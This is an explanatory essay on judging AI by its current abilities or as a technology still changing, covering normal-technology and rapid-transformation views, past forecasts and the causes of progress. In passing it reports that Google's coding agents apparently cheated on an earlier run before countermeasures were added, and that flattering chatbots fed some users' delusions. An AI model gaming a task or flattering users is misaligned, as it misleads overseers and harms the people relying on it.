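# Static and dynamic views of AI: judging it as it is now or as a stage toward something more powerful

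## What does it mean to treat AI as fixed or as changing?

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a disagreement about what to judge. Some people take a static view and judge AI by its current abilities, faults and uses, as if these will last. Others take a dynamic view and treat current systems as one stage of a technology that is still changing substantially.

The dynamic view has two main versions. On the normal technology view, AI will improve greatly but will change society over decades, as electricity did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named and explained this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On the rapid transformation view, AI may transform society within years, mainly by taking over the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the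 widely read scenario *AI 2027* (2025), holds a prominent form of this view. Much of the public debate is between these two versions, and the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), calls whether AI is normal the fundamental question. Fewer people openly defend the static view, which is mostly an assumption that readers have to infer from how someone words a claim.

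### One coding agent, three descriptions

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of a few dozen AI agents had built an entire operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt. Google put the cost at $916.92. A model is the trained program at the core of a modern AI system. An agent is a model that can act on its own over many steps because the code around it gives it memory, tools and access to other software.

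Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, examined Google's announcement and found a good deal missing. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, and Google's staff then added countermeasures and ran the task again. Toy operating systems are a common undergraduate exercise with plenty of public code to copy, and Google reported no check for copying. It also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Someone who judges the system as it is now could conclude that it needs elaborate instructions to do a familiar exercise, and that outsiders have no way to inspect the result. But Rabanser and colleagues also count the run among mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck.

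On the normal technology view, the same agent is a powerful machine that a person controls. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that a person has checked and will answer for. Coding agents compress the execution. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, estimated that execution was only about a third of the job even before agents, and compared the engineer to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting. The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *What Remains of Software Engineering* (2026), similarly reported in late November that agents are now extremely good at writing code but human engineers still seem to matter.

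Someone who holds the rapid transformation view sees the agent as an early AI researcher. Much of AI research consists of writing and running software, so an agent that writes software well can speed up the work that produces its successor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimates that this loop will begin in earnest in two to ten years, and the group expects it to end in models so capable that present lists of what AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

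All three observers could accept every fact about the run in May, but they differ over what it is evidence of. The product was also soon surpassed. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is AI changing fast?" can mean at least four things, and a person may answer yes to one and no to another. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public claims about AI, similarly separates AI's technical trajectory from its adoption and its impact.

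One question is whether AI capabilities will keep improving. A capability is what a system can do at its best on a task, and researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Developers have raised capabilities largely by scaling, which Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* explains as making models larger and training them on more data with more compute (the amount of calculation used to produce a model). The two dynamic camps hold similar views on this question. In their joint essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), they all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

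They disagree about how much a high score proves, partly because capability differs from reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system does a task across repeated tries and changed conditions. An agent that scores 70% may succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, so a company can give it those seven. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish the two cases. When the team measured both properties in models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years, accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

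The question is whether AI will remain a tool that people direct, however much it improves, or become a system that can pursue a whole project or fill a whole job by itself. The most extreme version of such a system is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which could do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* group sees current systems as forerunners of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would need long feedback from the real world, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet they concede in the joint essay that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

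The line between tool and agent has already proved hard to draw. In November 2025, both groups agreed that AI short of strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues described agents that did so on at least some kinds of software task. Nobody took this as the arrival of strong AGI, but it suggests that AI can become autonomous at some kinds of task well before others.

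Someone can expect strong AGI and still think it is fifty years away. The rapid transformation view depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. People who hold this view expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate steeply once AI does all of that research. Their dates vary: in the joint essay, the median estimates for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland, all of the *AI 2027* team. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years and bring "immense change". Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year, but also that they might not. All of these people refuse to rule out a short interval, which is a weaker commitment than forecasting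 one.

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one extreme, Narayanan observed, a model might propose many small adjustments to its own design, test them automatically and keep whatever works, which researchers have done with simpler programs for years. At the other, a company might replace the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. If a laboratory were reported to have achieved recursive self-improvement, readers still would not know how fast AI would improve.

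How quickly society feels the effects of AI depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, workplaces and institutions after its invention. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* that adoption follows a different logic from advances in capability, and that its pace depends on how fast people and organisations can change their ways. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars, which already exist and have a better safety record than human drivers, but have rolled out much more slowly than early predictions suggested. Transformative AI is the opposite case, meaning AI that causes rapid, radical change in nearly every part of society. The term describes an effect, so a system could in principle be strong AGI for some time before it was transformative.

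A person with a static view of AI still has no reason to expect little social change in the next few years, because AI's effects would keep changing even if its capabilities did not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remark that no one knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even considering only the spread of existing capabilities. Companion chatbots surprised most observers, as did the delusions that some users developed with flattering models.

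| Question | Static view | Normal technology view | Rapid transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will capabilities keep improving? | No, or not enough to matter | Yes, greatly | Yes, past the best humans |
| Will AI change in kind? | No | AI does more of the work; people and organisations keep control | Yes, into autonomous systems that can replace human researchers |
| How fast? | The question does not arise | Quickly on benchmarks, more slowly where progress needs real-world feedback | Steadily, then steeply once AI automates AI research |
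| How quickly will society feel it? | Only as today's systems spread | Over decades | Possibly within years |

People's views don't always fit a single column, because the answers in each column don't logically depend on one another. Someone may expect very capable AI soon, doubt that it will ever be autonomous, and still foresee an upheaval in office work.

### Why the normal technology view is not a static view

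The word "normal" is easy to misread. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal. Narayanan answers, there and elsewhere, that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics, and that by "normal" they mean a pattern of social change that earlier powerful technologies have followed.

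In their founding essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the world they describe is "one in which AI is far more advanced than it is today", and they do not claim that progress will stop there. They compare themselves to an observer at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The *AI 2027* group roughly accepts the description but rejects the prediction, since its members agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI is near.

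Narayanan and Kapoor have also done work that seems to treat AI as fixed. Their earlier book and newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with dubious and harmful applications already in use, and in *At a glance* they contrast it with the more forward-looking project that followed. Writing about the failures of present systems did not commit them to any opinion about future ones.

Morris nonetheless places the normal technology view at the slow end for technical progress as well as for adoption and impact. This is partly right, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent goal and reject any sudden take-off. But it fits poorly with Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, in which he said that models were improving rapidly and that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very fast. On the first of the four questions, he is closer to Kokotajlo than to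 someone who treats AI as fixed.

Narayanan and his co-author have become clearer about what would refute their account of AI and society. In September 2025 they wrote that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in institutions, regulations and physical processes. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. The two statements are compatible if the later one refers to self-improvement that overcomes those outside limits and the earlier one to any lesser kind. The later statement is still easier to refute, and better for that reason, because in it Narayanan names a development that would count against the view.

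### A belief, a method or a habit

People arrive at a static judgement of AI by different routes, and an argument that answers one of them may miss the others entirely.

The static view, as a belief, is that AI will stay much as it is. Clear examples are harder to find than the public debate suggests. Morris describes a narrative of "AI Denial", in which AI works poorly and improves slowly, and names as its representatives the psychologist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*. But by Morris's account, Marcus thinks the present technical approach will never succeed and recommends another, in which programs encode knowledge and logical rules explicitly, so his forecast is about one method of building AI. Bender and Hanna deny that any computer could have the richness of human intellect and experience, but a machine could lack that forever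 and still get steadily better at writing code.

A claim that AI has a fixed limit is most useful when it comes with a reason, because then someone can test it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), recalls a respectable argument for a ceiling on language models. These models write text one fragment at a time, and earlier ones used the same amount of computation on every fragment, however much depended on it. They also had to build on what they had already written, so an early mistake tended to carry through to the end. Developers then trained "reasoning" models to use more computation on hard problems and to go back over their own steps, and both obstacles shrank. Lazar concludes only that two reasons for expecting a ceiling had lost much of their force. The right way to answer a claim about AI's limits is with this kind of evidence about whether particular limits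 have held. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, went further in December 2026 and said that anyone who offers a fixed list of things AI will do is "reasoning from a bad premise". That criticism is fair when the list comes with no explanation, but a limit with a mechanism behind it deserves an answer on its merits.

As a method, the static view is a rule: judge only what can be observed. A person may follow it while fully expecting AI to change. There are decent motives for the rule, among them the poor record of social forecasting and the fact that many of the boldest promises come from companies with something to sell. Trend lines are no answer to someone who declines on principle to extrapolate. Lazar's reply is to offer a discipline for looking ahead. He calls the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions the technological horizon. Within it,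 he proposes asking conditional questions in place of predictions. Suppose agents become able to carry out long tasks without supervision, in an economy that large platform companies already dominate: what would follow? Probably a further concentration of power in those companies, he argues, and one can say so without forecasting that such agents will arrive. The need for this depends on timing, because where harm could spread before anyone has devised a remedy, waiting to observe it means waiting too long. (Whether attention to future systems takes something away from people whom present ones harm is a further dispute, between AI ethics and AI safety.)

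As a habit, the static view is a failure to ask which AI a claim is about. The best evidence of this habit comes from the research literature. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the specific models tested. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one publicly available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing each year. In a typical case they describe, researchers test a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off, the abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper turns this into a statement about AI.

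The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the sample. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was about a third as large. They also warn that a result from a model behind the frontier isn't necessarily wrong, since a newer model might fail the same test. A loosely worded abstract also doesn't show that its writers think AI has stopped changing, since they may be writing out of habit without having considered the question.

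If treating AI as fixed is a habit, the remedy is better labelling. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, found that the newest model named in a paper was typically about nine months old when the paper appeared. It recommends separating historical measurement from inference about the present, and updating only the claims that depend on the newest systems. A 500-day-old study may still be the best source on what happened when a hospital introduced a particular tool, while a benchmark result can mislead after only 20 days if it is presented as a claim about "AI" in general.

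### A different contrast: dynamism and stasis

The terms "static" and "dynamic" resemble a pair already used in AI policy, "stasis" and "dynamism". In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the writer Virginia Postrel contrasted dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated and engineered world that values stability and control. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, applied the contrast to AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). Toner thinks that several proposals popular among AI safety advocates lean towards stasis: keeping the number of leading AI projects small, licensing the training of the most advanced models, and limiting who can build or obtain dangerous capabilities (nonproliferation).

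Postrel's contrast is about how a society should respond to change, while the dispute between static and dynamic views of AI is about whether and how AI itself will change. A person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the other. The people Toner criticises for wanting too much control mostly want it because they expect AI to become extremely powerful. Toner also expects AI to advance a long way, but she sees both the technology and some of the proposed remedies as threats to an open-ended future. A free-market enthusiast might combine Postrel's dynamism with a static view of AI, seeing chatbots as a finished, fairly modest product and opposing any rules for them.

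The two contrasts overlap in one respect. Toner quotes Postrel's marks of stasis, which include rules that assume "that neither technologies nor tastes will change". A legislator can write such a rule for AI without having any theory of its future, simply by defining the regulated system by what it does this year.

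## How well have past judgements about AI's future held up?

People have made forecasts about AI for decades, and both static and dynamic views have led to mistakes. Some forecasters assumed the limits of their day would last and were proved wrong within years or even days. Others expected changes that came a decade late or never came.

### Limits that did not last

On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published David Moschella's article *Slow Progress Is Taking the Fear Out of Artificial Intelligence*. Moschella wrote that truly disruptive advances had yet to occur. He said the industry's main winners so far were the chip designer Nvidia and arguably TikTok, and that neither had changed business or society as AI's promoters had imagined. He listed twelve fears about AI, from mass unemployment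 to machines that outstrip human intelligence, and argued that each would be easier to handle because people would have years to do it. He predicted that machine intelligence would not surpass human intelligence "for a very long time, if ever".

Moschella expected AI to keep advancing, and he allowed 10 to 30 years for its most important capabilities to emerge. His mistake was to think policymakers could count on the pace of the previous six years continuing. The article's only endnote cites a web page he consulted on 30 November, the day ChatGPT was released, so he may well have written most of the article without seeing ChatGPT. Four years later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

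Numerical forecasts made in advance are better evidence than a single article, which may have been published at an unlucky time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The organisers published the early results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Models also beat expectations on three written tests, of mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, the superforecasters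 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

People who were thinking hard about rapid progress did only somewhat better. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded their odds of AI winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025 in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance more abruptly, gave it at least 16%.

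The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a limit on AI can now disappear. François Chollet designed them to measure reasoning on unfamiliar visual puzzles, where memorised knowledge is little help. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Small teams also improved quickly. The winning score in the public competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

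ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts a model into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve all of these worlds, while the best models scored under 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard harness | Score with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
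|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points to the gap between the two September scores and fairly warns against crediting the model with everything. But a limit that different software can remove was never likely to last, and the standard score also rose by more than 60 points in six months. A claim in March that AI could not find its way around an unfamiliar environment would have been right at the time but badly out of date by September.

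Both dynamic camps have made this kind of mistake too. In a joint essay in Asterisk in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. That problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI the same month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*,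 contrasted the models of 2023, which could not reliably add four-digit numbers, with one that had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The two groups behind the essay could reply that people chose these problems, and that mathematics is unlike most science because a computer can check every step without an experiment. On the first point, a mathematician who found the same proofs would get credit for a discovery, whoever had suggested the problem. The second point is a good one, and the forecast remains open for laboratory science, but for mathematics it failed more than two years early. The two groups predicted test scores better than they predicted what systems with such scores could do. In the same essay, they thought it possible that AI would match the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028.

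### Changes that came late, or not at all

Driverless cars are the standard example of expecting too much of AI. In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless cars through a mock city, and six teams finished. The result set off a multi-billion-dollar competition among companies and many confident predictions of when driverless cars would arrive. In 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

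Sixteen years after DARPA's race, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* judged that self-driving cars were still not ready for general use, even though Waymo and Cruise vehicles had driven millions of miles without a driver. It attributed this to problems that emerge only gradually. Engineers must teach a car to stay in its lane before they can learn how it handles blowing rubbish, and the car must drive many miles before it encounters a fire crew. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into a construction area and stop in wet concrete.

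General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, but by November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. The early enthusiasts were wrong about the date by a decade or more, but people who concluded from the delays of 2023 that the cars would never work as a business have also had to change their minds.

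Many people also expected AI-made propaganda and fake videos to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that this had not happened. Their earlier study of 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half involved no intent to deceive and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Those who predicted manipulation seem to have assumed that a shortage of convincing fakes was holding propagandists back. A small effect on voters would be hard to detect, though, so this is stronger evidence against a large effect than against any effect at all.

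Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast AI's technical progress very well and its social effects poorly. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Narayanan and Kapoor also call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them on a podcast. In a later discussion on Second Thoughts, he explained that he was referring to this essay when he remarked that AI propaganda had proved less effective than people feared. Narayanan and Kapoor had a stake in the verdict, because their theory holds that nobody can predict social effects from the technology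 alone. Kokotajlo had no such motive to agree, which makes his concession more persuasive.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. This was faster than the team expected, as their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2028, 2031 and 2031. The team has since graded the scenario three times, with quite different results.

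In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The best model had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while the scenario had predicted 85% by mid-2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure depended on how the team combined the results, since the median across individual predictions was 84%.

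Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. The team's errors again included politics and public opinion. The largest numerical miss was on how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, although the team suspected that it had picked a poor survey to measure this. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reports that this had not happened.

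Then in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

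This last result is the most important of the three and also the least secure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. That month, Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than the scenario implied, and that the gap is widening. The two findings could both be true, because the scenario may have underestimated the speed of research at one company while overestimating the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

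The team has also revised its forecasts in both directions. By November 2025 its members had moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, and a year later they brought their forecasts sharply forward. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. That seems a little harsh, because both companies have an interest in appearing to move fast, so it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside evaluator.

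An assessment of a forecast can go out of date as quickly as the forecast itself. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) checks the predictions that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It finds AI revenue well behind the figure of about $100 billion a year that he sketched, with $60 billion as the most generous estimate and Anthropic at $19–20 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

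### Why people expect too little

One cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant factor. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 after five more years. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. They did worse when growth was steeper, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

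Later researchers found the same bias where money and health were at stake. Levy and Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about compound growth, and estimated that about a third of them ignored compounding. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020 and found that participants tended to picture the spread of the coronavirus as a straight line. Unlike in 1975, instructions to avoid the error improved participants' estimates. They also increased support for social distancing.

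None of these experiments was about AI. The experimenters knew the rule behind the numbers, whereas nobody knows how long a trend in AI will last. The bias can explain why someone who accepts that AI is improving exponentially still expects next year's AI to be only slightly better than this year's, but it isn't evidence that the improvement is exponential.

People also change their standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives several examples. People treated chess as a test of thinking until a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. For 75 years the best-known test of machine intelligence was Alan Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. When GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the result got little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter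 argues that once machines master a skill, people dismiss it as mechanical so that humans still seem special. Santoro and Monin (2023) offer some experimental support, finding that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human.

Second Thoughts defends moving the goalposts. People once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, because every chess player they knew had it. Programmers then disproved this by building strong chess programs that searched through possible moves. GPT-4's success in a school biology exam similarly suggested that a huge store of knowledge could make up for shallow reasoning.

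This is a good defence as long as someone can explain how the machine passed without the ability the test was supposed to detect. It is weaker when the explanation always comes after the machine has passed and nobody will say what would count next time. ARC-AGI's designers have also raised their standard repeatedly, but they publish each new test while machines still fail it. What counts as AGI also matters commercially, since a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025 requires a panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. A forecaster who reclassifies every success as a trick risks concluding that nothing important happened during a decade of rapid progress.

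### Why people expect too much

People are poor at predicting when they will finish their own projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would complete their theses. On average, they guessed 34 days and took 55. Companies that announce a date for their own technology are in much the same position, and an early date also helps them attract customers and investors. Musk was selling cars when he promised the million robotaxis. The major AI companies, which say they will automate AI research by 2027 or 2028, are raising very large sums on that expectation. A financial interest is a reason to discount such claims, but it doesn't make them false, and METR's estimate points the same way as what the AI companies had been saying.

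Another cause of error is extending a trend beyond the conditions that produced it, which is almost the reverse of exponential growth bias. Passenger aircraft got much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted that ordinary travellers would be crossing the Atlantic in an hour by now. Speeds levelled off because fuel costs and noise mattered more. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about breadth, comparing AI's test results up to 2023 to a tennis player's wins in four major tournaments, which are no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France. The article observed that everything AI had mastered could be done in a few minutes without revision, and it doubted that making models larger would change this. That warning held only for a while, and three years later agents work through long software projects.

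Even when a trend continues, a small error in estimating its rate can lead to a large error in the forecast. A quantity that doubles every five months will be about 147 times greater after three years, but one that doubles every seven months will be only 35 times greater. With only a few noisy measurements, a forecaster can easily be unsure which rate is right. The *AI 2027* team had a related difficulty when it found an error in its published graph of the length of coding tasks AI can do. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the original graph but 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model.

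### Allowing for the memorable cases

Famous mistakes are a poor sample of past forecasts. People still share the ITIF article because ChatGPT made it look foolish, but not the many forecasts that correctly predicted little change. The best correction is to use a set of forecasts that someone recorded in advance and then graded in full.

The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report's own staff choose the questions and do the grading. A success rate of about half also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Still, the results suggest that a mixed record is more typical than spectacular failure or foresight.

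The 2022 tournament is more revealing, because it covered several subjects and 38 of its 172 questions have now been settled. The forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated green technology, so they were not timid about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000.

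The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change is therefore a reasonable default for much of the world, which may be why sensible people apply it to AI without noticing. But it would have failed on all four of the AI questions, where scores rose substantially.

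More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. But they also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. This doesn't fit the lesson of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, that technology moves faster than expected and society more slowly, because revenue is an effect on society, or at least an early sign of one, and it exceeded the forecast.

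The graded forecasts are strong evidence against the static view of AI's capabilities. AI's failure on a well-defined test has been a poor guide to whether it would still fail a few years later, and lately even a few months later. The forecasts give much less support to dated predictions of social change. Forecasts of human-level AI have an even weaker record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 of them and found that both experts and amateurs most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.

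The record also does little to settle the argument between the normal technology view and the rapid transformation view. In the tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much they worried about long-term catastrophe. The two camps' near-term predictions overlap so much that some observers expect little evidence to distinguish them before strong AGI arrives. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland argued that useful evidence will appear earlier, but that people may miss it because it won't be obvious. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

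## What reasons are there to expect AI to keep changing quickly?

Past forecasts are a good reason to doubt claims that AI has reached its limits, but progress will continue only as long as its causes do. AI has progressed because of the resources developers put into it, and the largest uncertainty is whether AI can now supply some of those resources itself.

### What makes AI improve

Training compute is the easiest input to count. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about one doubling every five months. Training uses only part of this supply, since companies also need computing to run finished models. The growth was so fast partly because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could quickly adapt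 the designs to AI.

Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Outsiders can rarely measure this directly because companies keep their methods secret, but METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Something else must have improved faster, whether algorithms, data or the way Anthropic's researchers work. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

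Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five inputs to AI progress, which are compute, the quantity of data, the quality of data, the length of training and a training goal that still works at larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, notes that Amodei's basic account of progress hasn't changed since 2017.

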